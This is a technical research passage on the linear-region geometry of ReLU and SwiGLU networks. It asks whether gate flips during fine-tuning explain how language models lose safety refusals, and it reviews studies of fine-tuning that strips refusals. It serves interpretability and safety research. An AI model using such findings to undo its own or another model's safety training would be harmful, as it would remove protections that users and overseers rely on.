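Training could in principle break these limits by increasing T, so they trained networks to test this. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started very close to the number of units, dipped early in training and then recovered, never moving far from its starting value. They then trained networks on tasks where having more regions should help. A network with 96 units had to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. It started near the predicted 96²/2 =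 4,608 regions, and the count rose only modestly as it memorised more points.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the theory for trained networks is incomplete. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) counts gate switches along straight lines between inputs, but it also proves theorems only for random weights and relies on experiments for trained ones.

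### Distance to the nearest boundary

For a given input, let z_i be the total of unit i and ∇z_i its gradient, which describes how fast the total changes as the input moves. The distance to the nearest partition boundary is then

min over i of |z_i| / ‖∇z_i‖

Like the radius within which no gate flips, the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is a minimum over all units, so it tends to shrink as a network grows. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, at initialisation, the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of units. They do not prove a matching upper limit, but they measured the distance for 10,000 random points throughout training on MNIST. Multiplied by the number of units, it stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5. Real training and test images gave similar results.

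For a network with 192 units, that range is about 0.002 to 0.008. If the same rule held for 300,000 units, it would be about 0.000001 to 0.000005, and nearly every input would lie very close to some boundary. Suppose a researcher finds that all the requests a model stopped refusing had been within 0.00001 of a boundary. The requests it still refuses would probably be just as close, as would harmless requests such as those for recipes, so the finding would give little support to the partition account.

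Closeness to the nearest boundary could still be somewhat informative if the researcher compared these groups, because the measured distances varied by many orders of magnitude between points. But the nearest boundary may belong to a unit unrelated to refusal.

Even a complete map of the input space would not determine how large a weight change flips a gate. For a first-layer unit with weight vector w and total z for the input x, the input has to move by at least |z|/‖w‖ to flip the gate. If the input stays fixed, the weights and bias together have to move by at least |z|/√(‖x‖² + 1). Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's function, regions and distances in input space unchanged. But it also doubles z, so flipping the gate takes twice as large a weight change in absolute terms, although the change is no larger relative to the unit's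 own weights.

### Neighbouring regions with nearly equal maps

A count also weights every region equally. Consider two functions of one input between 0 and 1. One rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so it has two regions. The other zigzags between 0 and 0.0001, changing direction every 0.01, so it has 100 regions even though it is almost flat.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, proposed a measure that separates such cases, which they call *absolute deviation*. Choose two inputs, x_0 and x_1, and draw a straight line between the network's outputs at those inputs. The measure is the area between this line and the actual output along the way:

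‖x_1 − x_0‖ · ∫ |f(x_0 + t(x_1 − x_0)) − (1 − t)·f(x_0) − t·f(x_1)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

The result is 0.5 for the single peak and 0.00005 for the zigzag. For a classifier with several outputs, they compute the area for each output and take the length of the resulting vector.

They compared this measure with region density in two standard image classifier designs, VGG8 and ResNet18, along 1,024 looping paths, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. It would be close to 1 if paths with more regions also had larger deviations.

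They also trained the classifiers on images with some wrong labels, which forces a network to learn a more complicated function. Absolute deviation rose on practically every path. Region density rose on most paths for ResNet18, but for VGG8 it fell on practically every path, wrongly suggesting a simpler function.

Their result on model size is the most relevant to the partition account. They trained ResNet18 at increasing widths on data with 20% wrong labels, and region density rose steadily with width. Absolute deviation rose until the network was just wide enough to fit every training label, then fell along with the error on new images. The widest networks had the most regions, but the maps in neighbouring regions had become more alike.

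If language models behave similarly, requests to a larger model would cross more boundaries during fine-tuning, but each crossing would matter less. It is quite uncertain whether language models do behave this way, because the models tested were image classifiers and each path connected near-copies of one image. A path from a refused request to an answered one might be quite different.

Researchers still use region counts to measure complexity, as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) does. Gamba and colleagues' results suggest also reporting how much the linear maps differ between regions.

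### Why exact counting is intractable

Most experiments count regions along lines or in flat slices because counting all of them is computationally infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region that they collected. It is therefore at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient general method.

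Deciding whether a network has more than one region is already computationally hard with two hidden layers, if regions are defined by the network's function rather than its gates. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each corner of a cube in the input space represents one assignment of true or false to the formula's variables, and the network outputs zero everywhere except for a small bump near each corner that satisfies the formula. The network therefore has more than one region exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast test for extra regions would also be a fast test for whether a formula has a solution. With three or more hidden layers, it is intractable even to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^n of the true number of regions, where n is the number of inputs.

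The same construction implies that deciding whether two networks with at least two hidden layers compute the same function is intractable in general. No efficient general procedure can therefore certify that fine-tuning left a network's behaviour unchanged on every input. These results concern the worst case, though, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks might allow faster algorithms because they seem to have fewer regions.

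The competing definitions also make published counts hard to compare. According to the same survey, Montúfar and colleagues counted closed connected areas on which the function is affine, while Pascanu and colleagues counted open ones. The survey also found a published algorithm that counts a different kind of region from the one its author claimed.

Even the gate-based count, which suits a study of gate flips, may include flips that have no effect on behaviour, for example when the unit's output weight is zero.

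### How regions fit together

In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) study how regions are arranged rather than how many there are. They treat each region as a node in a graph and link two nodes if their regions share a wall. For almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth.

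Lines in a plane suggest why. A hundred lines in general position cut each other into 100 pieces each, which makes 10,000 pieces in total. Each piece borders two regions, so the 5,051 regions have an average of 20,000/5,051, or about 3.96, neighbours, just under the limit of 4. For deep networks, whose boundaries bend, Gaines and Bi remove one unit's boundary at a time and track which regions merge.

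They also bound the number of walls that separate the two most distant regions. For ℓ layers of at most m units, the bound is (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. Trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions on average, each with about 9.8 neighbours. Getting from any region to any other took at most about 71 crossings, far below the bound of 83,521.

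The researchers found that regions containing training data had more neighbours than average in all three real datasets they tried, but they do not yet know why. An input in such a region has more walls around it, and so more gates that could be the first to flip, though the nearest wall is not necessarily closer. Averages over all regions may therefore be a poor guide to real requests.

The analysis covered only small final parts of the image classifiers, to keep the computation feasible. For two of the datasets, the search stopped after 8 million regions, and any missing regions that contained sampled data points were then added. The theorems cover fully connected ReLU networks. It is still unknown how skip connections, which every transformer layer has, change the geometry.

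### Region counts and refusal

The toy filter refuses whenever its output is positive. Reversing the sign of its output weights and its constant leaves every partition boundary in place, so every count, distance and neighbour relation stays the same. But the filter now answers every input it used to refuse, and refuses every input it used to answer unless the output is exactly zero. We therefore can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one by counting regions. Comparing the counts before and after fine-tuning doesn't help either, since a model can lose all its refusals without any change in the count.

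Counts are more useful for judging whether a model could be verified region by region. Within one region the network is a single affine map, so linear programming can search the region for an input that the model should refuse but answers. Checking every region this way is practical for a small network or a low-dimensional slice, but impractical for a block where the number of possible regions has a thousand digits, unless the search can skip nearly all of them.

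Counts can also supply a baseline for gate flips. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, a line crossed roughly as many boundaries as the network had units. A large model should therefore show many flips whenever its internal vectors move, whether the request is harmful or harmless, so finding that fine-tuning flipped thousands of gates on a harmful request would mean little by itself. A useful comparison would be the number of flips when the same vector moves the same distance in random directions. If the requests the model no longer refuses had far more flips than this baseline, that would support the claim that fine-tuning moves boundaries across harmful requests in particular. The frozen-gate test would still be needed to show whether those flips caused the model to stop refusing.

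The baseline has to be measured near the requests, because the density of region boundaries around an input (its local complexity) can differ from the average and change during training.

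## How regions move during training

At the start of training, a ReLU network's random weights determine where its partition boundaries lie. Training then moves the boundaries, and may leave many or almost none of them near a typical input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that boundaries first gather around the training data and much later move away from it, towards the decision boundary. They call this later movement *region migration*.

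### Measuring local complexity

Counting regions exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Humayun and colleagues estimate *local complexity*, the density of partition boundaries around an input. They usually pick 25 random perpendicular directions and step 0.005 from the input both ways along each, which gives a frame of 50 points. They then compute every first-layer unit's total at all 50 points and count the units whose total is positive at some points and negative at others, because those units' boundaries cut through the frame. The first layer's outputs at these points form the frame for the second layer, and so on. Local complexity is the sum of the counts over all layers.

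In the three-unit refusal network, a frame of radius 0.06 along the two axes, centred on the request (0.6, 0.4), has the points (0.66, 0.4), (0.54, 0.4), (0.6, 0.46) and (0.6, 0.34). Unit 3's total, x2 − 0.45, is 0.01 at the third point and negative at the others, so unit 3 counts towards the local complexity. Units 1 and 2 are on at all four points and don't count, so the local complexity is 1. With a radius of 0.04 it would be 0, because unit 3 would be off at all four points.

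The count is approximate because each layer distorts the frame, though in a convolutional network the distortion stayed small for radii up to about 0.014. On a small network trained on MNIST, the counts rose and fell with the exact region counts from SplineCam.

A drop in the count can have two causes. The boundaries in a layer's own input space may have moved away from the data, or earlier layers may now map the neighbourhood to a smaller patch that fits between boundaries that haven't moved.

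### From the data to the decision boundary

In their main example, Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the training images fell at first, rose as the network fitted the images, and began to fall again after roughly 10,000 steps.

During the second descent, local complexity also fell around randomly chosen points. SplineCam pictures of a flat slice through three training images showed that the region boundaries had concentrated around the decision boundary. In a related run with larger initial weights, two windows near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions after about 95,000 steps, while two windows of the same area further away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

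Robustness to adversarial inputs improved at about the same time. These are images altered slightly in whatever way misleads the network most. The MNIST network began to classify them correctly after about 10,000 steps, long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images. The researchers call this *delayed robustness* and regard it as a form of *grokking*, a sudden improvement long after a network has fitted its training data. Their explanation is that each training image ends up in a large region with a single affine map, so a small alteration no longer moves it through many different maps.

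A similar pattern appeared in a small GPT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. Its units use the GeLU, a smooth version of the ReLU, so a "boundary" here is only where a unit's total changes sign. Local complexity around the text's token vectors was very high after 197 steps. By step 372,759 it was concentrated away from them, especially in the deeper layers. The second descent began before test accuracy peaked and continued as the model became robust to small changes in its token vectors.

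Region migration weakens or disappears with batch normalisation, a common technique that shifts and rescales each unit's total using its average and spread over a batch of inputs. Batch normalisation keeps boundaries close to the training data. A convolutional network trained with it on CIFAR-10 did not become robust, and local complexity kept rising in a larger network trained with it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Language models normally rescale each token's vector separately, so this exception may not apply to them.

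Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why migration happens so late. A classifier's output has to change most sharply at the decision boundary, which is a plausible reason for bends to collect there, but it doesn't explain the delay because it applies equally early in training. Bigger networks, bigger batches and more correctly labelled data all made migration happen earlier, while random labels, which a network can only memorise, delayed it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) offers a partial explanation of the timing in modular arithmetic tasks, which are often used to study grokking. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the vectors of unseen examples towards those of training examples with the same label, and local complexity tracks that movement.

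### Replications and a challenge

Other groups have since found that training redistributes boundaries. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late drop in local complexity and the gain in robustness on MNIST. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* compares gate switches along lines between test inputs before and after training. How the switches changed depended strongly on whether the line joined inputs of the same class or different classes.

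Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, extended the finding to image transformers and to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In Pythia, local complexity fell and robustness rose relatively early in training, which they attribute to the much larger dataset. But this robustness was very limited, with only 6.6% of the 160-million-parameter model's next-token predictions staying the same under attack.

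The link to robustness is now in dispute. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) claims to refute earlier findings and explanations. Humayun and colleagues helped to reproduce their original results for that paper. Resting an argument about refusal on delayed robustness would be unwise while the dispute is open. The partition account needs only the more modest claim that training moves boundaries relative to the inputs that matter.

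### Why boundaries might leave the data

Patel and Montúfar use a definition of local complexity that is easier to analyse. They add a little random noise to every bias and ask how much boundary, on average, passes through a tiny ball around an input. If z_i is the total of unit i, this comes to approximately

LC ≈ Σ E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · φ(z_i(x)) ]

where φ is the bell curve of the noise and E is an average over the data and the noise. The sum includes a unit only where it can affect the output. A unit contributes most when its total is close to zero and changes quickly as the input moves.

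From this they derive three links, the first of which is to representation learning. They define a layer's *local rank* as the number of independent directions in which its totals can move when the input moves slightly. Local complexity is at most a constant times the sum of the square roots of the layers' local ranks, so a network that reduces its inputs to a few relevant features must have few boundaries near the data, unless its totals become much steeper. When they trained networks with 100 inputs and two outputs on synthetic data, local rank and local complexity fell together late in training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 in layers 2 to 4.

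Local complexity is linked to robustness through the average steepness of the network's output around the data. Apart from some correction terms, local complexity is at least a constant times this steepness divided by the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change. Low local complexity, meaning few boundaries, therefore implies a flat output as long as this magnification stays limited. In the main MNIST experiment, which started from larger weights than usual, the output did become flatter as local complexity fell. With ordinary starting weights, robustness still improved and local complexity still fell, but steepness sometimes rose because the later layers magnified changes more. Flatness therefore can't fully explain the robustness.

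Local complexity has an upper limit that depends on the smallest weights able to produce the same function. Weight decay lowers this limit by penalising large weights. In the accompanying experiments, stronger weight decay went with lower local complexity at the end of training and an earlier drop. Humayun and colleagues found a less regular effect, in which weight decay hastened or delayed migration depending on its strength. The theory doesn't resolve this difference, because an upper limit on local complexity doesn't determine when the drop will occur.

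Fahradyan and colleagues propose a more concrete mechanism based on *massive activations*, a few entries in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Trained networks often develop such entries. A massive activation pushes a unit's total far from zero unless the unit gives it very little weight, so the vector is far from most boundaries.

To test this, they set the largest entries to zero. Local complexity rose from 11.7 to 43.1 in a small GPT and from 2,483 to 3,256 in the smallest Pythia model they tested this way, while zeroing the same number of random entries hardly changed it. This is evidence that the massive activations help keep boundaries away. But accuracy also fell, from 63% to 26% in the GPT, so the intervention damaged the models in other ways too. Random entries are also a weak control because most are already small.

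### Distance for inputs and distance for weights

Local complexity reflects distances to boundaries in input space. The weight change needed to flip a gate can shrink while those distances grow, so region migration doesn't necessarily protect gates against fine-tuning.

A unit with weights 0.3 and 0.02, a bias of 0 and the input (1, 0) has a total of 0.3. The input would have to move by about 1.0 to reach the boundary, and the weights and bias would have to move by about 0.21 to flip the gate. If the second input number becomes a massive activation of 100, the total rises to 2.3 and the distance to the boundary in input space grows to about 7.6. But a change of only 0.023 in the weights and bias is now enough to flip the gate, because any change to the second weight is multiplied by 100.

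A real transformer would limit this effect by rescaling the vector before the MLP block, a step that the theory of Fahradyan and colleagues leaves out. The example still shows that a model can become more robust to altered inputs and more fragile under weight changes at the same time. Measurements of local complexity can't show whether this happens to safety-trained models, so answering that would take other experiments.

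### Gate flips per training step

Pérez-Corral and colleagues, who proved that small enough weight changes flip no gates, also measured flips directly. They trained 18 combinations of model and dataset from scratch. The models included small ReLU networks, image classifiers and transformers such as GPT-2. They replaced any smooth units with ReLUs, and in transformers they tracked only the MLP blocks.

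After every batch, Pérez-Corral and colleagues measured the average absolute change in the weights since the previous batch, and the share of gates that had flipped over the same step on a fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed both curves and rescaled each to range from roughly 0 to roughly 1, then divided the average of the weight curve by the average of the gate curve. A ratio above 1 means that gate flips died down more quickly, relative to their peak, than weight changes did.

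The ratio averaged 3.85, but a few transformers pull the average up, and the median is about 2.7. GPT-2 had the highest ratio, at about 12. For ResNet34, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio was only 1.12, so its gates settled hardly any faster than its weights. The ratio was 0.71 for a small network trained on MNIST, and the paper attributes this low value to large fluctuations in the gates during the first batches.

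These ratios compare average heights, not lengths of time. GPT-2's average heights were 0.97 for weight changes and 0.08 for gate flips, and the resulting ratio of 12 doesn't mean that the gates settled 12 times sooner. The gates did settle early relative to their peak, but the weight changes stayed near their maximum for almost the whole run. The optimiser, AdamW, probably explains much of why the weight changes stayed high, because its step size depends mainly on the learning rate, which the researchers didn't lower over time.

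The rescaling also removes the actual number of flips. If the share of gates flipping per batch falls from 20% to 10% in one run and from 0.2% to 0.1% in another, the two runs can produce the same curve. A steady background of flips disappears too, because the rescaling sets the lowest values to zero. The missing number is important for the partition account because even a low rate can add up. If 0.1% of gates flip at each step, 300 steps could change 30% of them, or almost none if the same few gates keep switching back and forth.

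Activation patterns don't always stop changing during training. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a network with 16 hidden units that learns to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With a fixed learning rate, its activation patterns kept changing late in training while its error continued to shrink.

### Lazy training and feature learning

How much the gates change depends partly on the kind of training. In *lazy training*, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) showed that this comes from how the network's output is scaled. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by 100, the unscaled output only has to change by 0.01 to change the final output by 1. The weights can therefore move much less, so the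 totals hardly change and few gates flip.

Very wide networks with standard random weights can end up in the same situation, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) analyse a simple case where training adjusts only the biases of a single hidden layer. As long as no gate flips, this amounts to linear regression with the gate states as inputs. They prove that the share of units whose gates flip during training shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider. Patel and Montúfar add that if the weights of a network with one hidden layer move by at most ε, its local complexity changes by at most a constant times ε.

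In *feature learning*, units change what they respond to, and many gates can flip. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2023) works through a case simple enough to follow from beginning to end. A network with one hidden layer and very small initial weights has to separate two nearly identical inputs, one of which appears four times as often as the other.

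First, the units that stay active quickly line up along two directions, while the others switch off for good. Accuracy then stays at 80% for a long time because the network gives the common answer to both inputs. No gates flip during this period, and they are still the same when accuracy rises to 100%. After that, all the active units that favour the common answer switch off for the rare input. Later, the active units that favour the rare answer switch back on for the common input, and the gates stay fixed from then on.

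So gate flips can come in bursts after long quiet periods, and a low flip rate late in training doesn't guarantee that the pattern is final. In this example, the network's behaviour also changed before the gates did. A researcher who compared only the initial and final networks would find flipped gates and better accuracy, and could easily conclude that the flips caused the improvement, even though the improvement came first.

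Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks perform worse when forced into lazy training, so laziness is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. But they trained those networks from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned its features, so it may be much closer to lazy. Their criterion for squared-error training predicts lazier training when the model's outputs start closer to their targets, and a chat model can already answer everyday instructions reasonably well before anyone fine-tunes it on them. This is only suggestive, since language models don't train on squared error and the criterion assumes a smooth model.

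### Early settling and late migration

Pérez-Corral and colleagues found that gates mostly settle early in training. This is compatible with Humayun and colleagues' finding that boundaries move a lot late in training.

The experiments cover very different lengths of training. Humayun and colleagues' MNIST run, with 1,000 images and batches of 200, amounts to 20,000 passes through the data. Pérez-Corral and colleagues trained their MNIST network for 15 passes. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a small transformer on modular division. Its training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but it answered unseen problems reliably only after about 100,000. They regard region migration as part of this slow second phase, which an experiment that stops early would miss.

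One study also measured how much the regions changed per batch, while the other measured the accumulated result. Barely visible changes can add up to a new arrangement of regions over ten thousand steps.

A boundary can move without flipping any of the gates that researchers track. For example, if the boundary nearest to an image moves from a distance of 0.0001 to 0.02 and stays on the same side of the image, local complexity around the image falls but the image's activation pattern doesn't change. Region migration is mostly movement away from the data, so in principle it could happen with very few gate flips on the data itself.

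### A few hundred steps of fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues saw Llama lose refusals in LoRA runs of 200 steps, while migration in the MNIST network took tens of thousands of steps. Step counts aren't strictly comparable across models, learning rates and datasets, but 200 steps of fine-tuning are unlikely to repeat the slow migration. Fine-tuning starts from the partition left by earlier training.

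Partitions can still change quickly. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* describes an image network set up to fail by giving nearly the same output for every input. It lost about 95% of its regions within roughly 150 steps. The network started from random weights, so it is a poor model of fine-tuning, but it shows that a few hundred steps can be enough to change a partition substantially. It also shows that a network with fewer boundaries isn't necessarily better.

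The early settling that Pérez-Corral and colleagues observed doesn't rule out flips during fine-tuning either, because their gates settled while the training data stayed the same. Fine-tuning brings new data, which can push totals in directions the earlier training never did.

No one appears to have published a count of the gates that flip on harmful requests when a language model loses its refusals. Three studies come near it:

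- *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) follows MLP activation patterns in Qwen and Gemma models during full fine-tuning. It records each unit's signed output at the last token of the prompt, and finds that training on one type of relation can move that type's pattern across many units without a matching change in a related type. But each unit's output in these models is the product of a smooth gate and a second number, so its sign can change without any change in the gate.
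- *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers four fine-tuning tasks, including one on jailbreak data. The models' internal vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the originals. The researchers also passed these vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Measured in those features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. A small movement can therefore switch many features on or off, but these switches belong to the autoencoder and not to the model.
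- *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For 75.4% of MLP units, the token most closely associated with the unit's weights was the same in both. This describes what the units represent, and says nothing about whether they are on for a given request.

The autoencoder result is the most instructive of the three because it shows how much a flip count depends on the partition. A movement that barely changes the vector's direction still produces a large flip count if the thresholds are fine enough.

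Region migration can also make flip counts misleading. If boundaries gather around the surface between refusing and complying, which no one has shown for a language model, requests close to that surface would have more boundaries nearby, so fine-tuning would probably flip more of their gates. These requests also have the lowest refusal scores, so a small change to the maps alone could make the model comply. Flips and lost refusals would then be correlated even if the flips had no effect. A fair comparison would match requests by their refusal score before fine-tuning, then check whether those with more flips lose their refusals more often.

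## Which parts of a transformer are piecewise linear

Counting the gates that flip on a harmful request assumes that the model's units switch between on and off. Every unit in a ReLU network does this, and the network is an affine map once those states are fixed. In each layer of a current language model, the MLP block, attention, and the normalisation step that rescales each token's vector may not fit this description. The rest of the layer is linear because it only multiplies by weight matrices and adds results to the residual stream.

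### Hard and smooth gates

The MLP block of the original transformer multiplied its input by a matrix, applied a ReLU to each entry of the result, and multiplied by a second matrix. This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it is exactly piecewise linear. GPT-2 replaced the ReLU with a smooth function called the GELU, and many newer models use another smooth function, the SiLU (also called Swish). The SiLU multiplies its input t by σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

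| Total | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.000 | 4.967 |

Smooth activation functions such as SiLU have no corner at zero. SiLU multiplies an input of −0.01 by 0.4975 and an input of 0.01 by 0.5025, so the multiplier doesn't jump when the input changes sign. Researchers can still call the sign change a gate flip, but it only marks a point in a gradual transition.

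Most current models also give each unit a second set of input weights. In SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced, a unit with gate weights g and second weights u computes

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and usually has no biases. A variant called ReGLU uses a ReLU in place of the SiLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU blocks.

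### Smooth gates as soft regions

One way to rescue the region picture is to let an input belong to several regions at once, to different degrees. A ReLU picks the larger of two functions, zero and the total t, so it assigns each input to one side of a boundary. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, replace this choice with a probability. They treat inputs as noisy points scattered around one centre per region, and calculate how likely an input is to have come from each centre. For a ReLU unit, the probability of the "on" side is e^t/(e^t + e^0), which equals σ(t). Averaging the two functions by their probabilities gives

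σ(t)·t + (1 − σ(t))·0 = t·σ(t)

which is the SiLU. As the noise shrinks to zero, the probability becomes 0 or 1 and the SiLU turns into the ReLU. A more general version has a setting β between 0 and 1 and multiplies t by σ(βt/(1 − β)). It approaches the ReLU as β approaches 1 and equals the SiLU at 0.5. Near 0 it simply halves every total, so the regions disappear.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) applies this argument to Llama 2 and Mistral models and concludes that the formula A_ω x + b_ω describes the MLP blocks of language models exactly. It also points out that a unit without a bias has a boundary through the origin, because g·x is zero when x is zero. Multiplying x by a positive number never moves it across such a boundary, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Adding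 the block's input back to its output doesn't move the boundaries, since max(0, t) + t equals max(t, 2t), which still bends at t = 0. The signs of a token's gate totals therefore identify its region, and the paper uses statistics of those signs to detect toxic text.

The cone argument is sound, but "exactly" is too strong. The multiplier is 0.731 for a total of 1 and 0.750 for a total of 1.1, although both totals lie on the same side of the boundary. In an affine map, the multiplier would be constant.

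The affine map may still be a good approximation for some units. The SiLU never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.278, which is negligible for a unit whose totals are typically around 20, but for a total of 1 the difference is 27% of the ReLU's output. Both this comparison and the code that Balestriero and colleagues published for identifying regions cover only the gate. They leave out the factor u·x, which causes a more basic problem.

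### Why SwiGLU is quadratic inside a region

Suppose the gates were perfectly hard, as in ReGLU. Let d_i be the output weights of unit i. In a region where a fixed set of units is on, the block computes

f(x) = Σ d_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x)

= Σ d_i (xᵀ g_i u_iᵀ x)

where the sums run over the units that are on. Each of these units multiplies one linear function of the input by another, so the map inside the region is quadratic. Doubling x quadruples the output, whereas multiplication by a fixed matrix would double it.

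With a single input number and both weights equal to 1, a ReGLU unit computes x² for positive x and zero otherwise. A lemma in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) shows that adding the same unit applied to −x gives x² everywhere. The same is true of SwiGLU, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 and so x²σ(x) + x²σ(−x) = x². Two smooth units can therefore compute x² exactly, which no piecewise affine function can do on any interval. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) accordingly describes gated blocks as piecewise quadratic.

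Removing the SiLU from a SwiGLU block leaves only the product (g·x)(u·x), so the block has no gates or partition boundaries, and one quadratic formula covers the whole input space. According to *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), these "bilinear" layers perform about as well as SwiGLU. A capable MLP block therefore doesn't need a partition, though a trained SwiGLU model may still rely on its gates.

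Stacking gated blocks also bends the boundaries. A gate in the second block switches where g·y = 0, and y is the first block's input plus that block's quadratic output. The boundary is therefore a curved surface in the first block's input space. Each block's regions have flat sides only in that block's own input space.

The product also complicates the frozen-gate test. Take a ReGLU unit with g·x = 2 and u·x = 3, whose output is 6. After fine-tuning, g·x is 1 and u·x is still 3, so the output drops to 3 even though no gate has flipped. If the experimenter freezes the gate's on-off state, the output stays at 3, which correctly places the whole drop inside the region. But if the experimenter freezes the gate's value at 2, the output returns to 6, and the gate seems responsible for the drop. A report of a frozen-gate test on a SwiGLU model would have to specify whether the experimenter froze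 the gate's on-off state or its value.

A flip can also change the output more in a ReGLU block than in a plain ReLU block. When a ReLU unit flips, its contribution changes by at most its output weight times the distance its total moved. For a ReGLU unit, this limit is multiplied by the size of u·x. If u·x is 10, a gate total that crosses zero while moving 0.01 can change the output by up to 0.1 times the output weight.

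### What passes through a closed gate

Unlike a ReLU, the SiLU doesn't shut off completely when a unit's gate total is negative. It multiplies u·x by a small negative number, which can reach −0.278, or −0.170 for a GELU gate. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured the sum of these contributions in ten gated language models. Between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a given token, meaning their totals were zero or negative.

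Dam and Gopalakrishnan started from an earlier finding that neighbouring layers partly cancel out. On average, what one layer adds to the residual stream points slightly against what the previous layer added. The earlier researchers suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a more mechanical cause. Suppose a closed gate has the value −0.2, and the unit's output weights point in the same direction as u. The unit then adds −0.2 times the vector's component along u, scaled by the size of the weights, back along nearly the same direction, which shrinks the component slightly. Together, many such units *damp* the previous layer's contribution. In all ten models, these closed units accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because open units with the same alignment have the opposite effect.

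They then made the gates close fully in one MLP block by setting the negative values to zero, and the damping almost vanished. On a scale where 1 means the block completely cancels the previous contribution, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.336 before the change and −0.010 after it, while Llama-3.2-1B dropped from 0.497 to −0.032. They acknowledge that this nearly restates the first result, because it removes the terms they had already identified.

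In a stronger test, the Qwen model was trained on a further 249 million tokens while the negative values were gradually scaled down to zero. The open units could have taken over the damping, but they didn't. The damping ended at −0.002, compared with 0.320 in a model given the same training with its usual gates. The altered model also predicted text somewhat less well, but models that lost as much accuracy through changes to their open gates still showed the cancellation.

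The results for networks trained from scratch are less consistent. In one small design, all three ordinary models showed cancellation, but only one of the four models without leaky gates did. Those four models had about a fifth of the usual average damping, and needed 8.7 billion tokens to predict text as well as the ordinary models did after 5.7 billion. Under two other training recipes, even the ordinary models showed no cancellation. In a public pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the one with ReGLU came closer to cancelling than the one with SwiGLU, the opposite of what we would expect if leaky gates caused cancellation. So leaky gates explain the damping in the released models studied, but networks can evidently develop the same behaviour in other ways.

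The main implication for the partition account is that closed gates can't be ignored. Replacing the smooth gates of a SwiGLU model with zeros and ones would remove the leak through closed gates, along with whatever the test was meant to measure. A closed gate's contribution can also change substantially while the gate stays closed. When its total rises from −5 to −1.3, the SiLU's output goes from −0.033 to −0.278, a larger change than the 0.1 produced when a total crosses zero from −0.1 to 0.1.

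The leak is probably not specific to harmful requests, though. In ordinary web text, MLP blocks damped the parts of a contribution that improved the model's predictions at nearly the same rate as the parts that worsened them. They also damped random directions almost as strongly as the previous layer's actual contribution.

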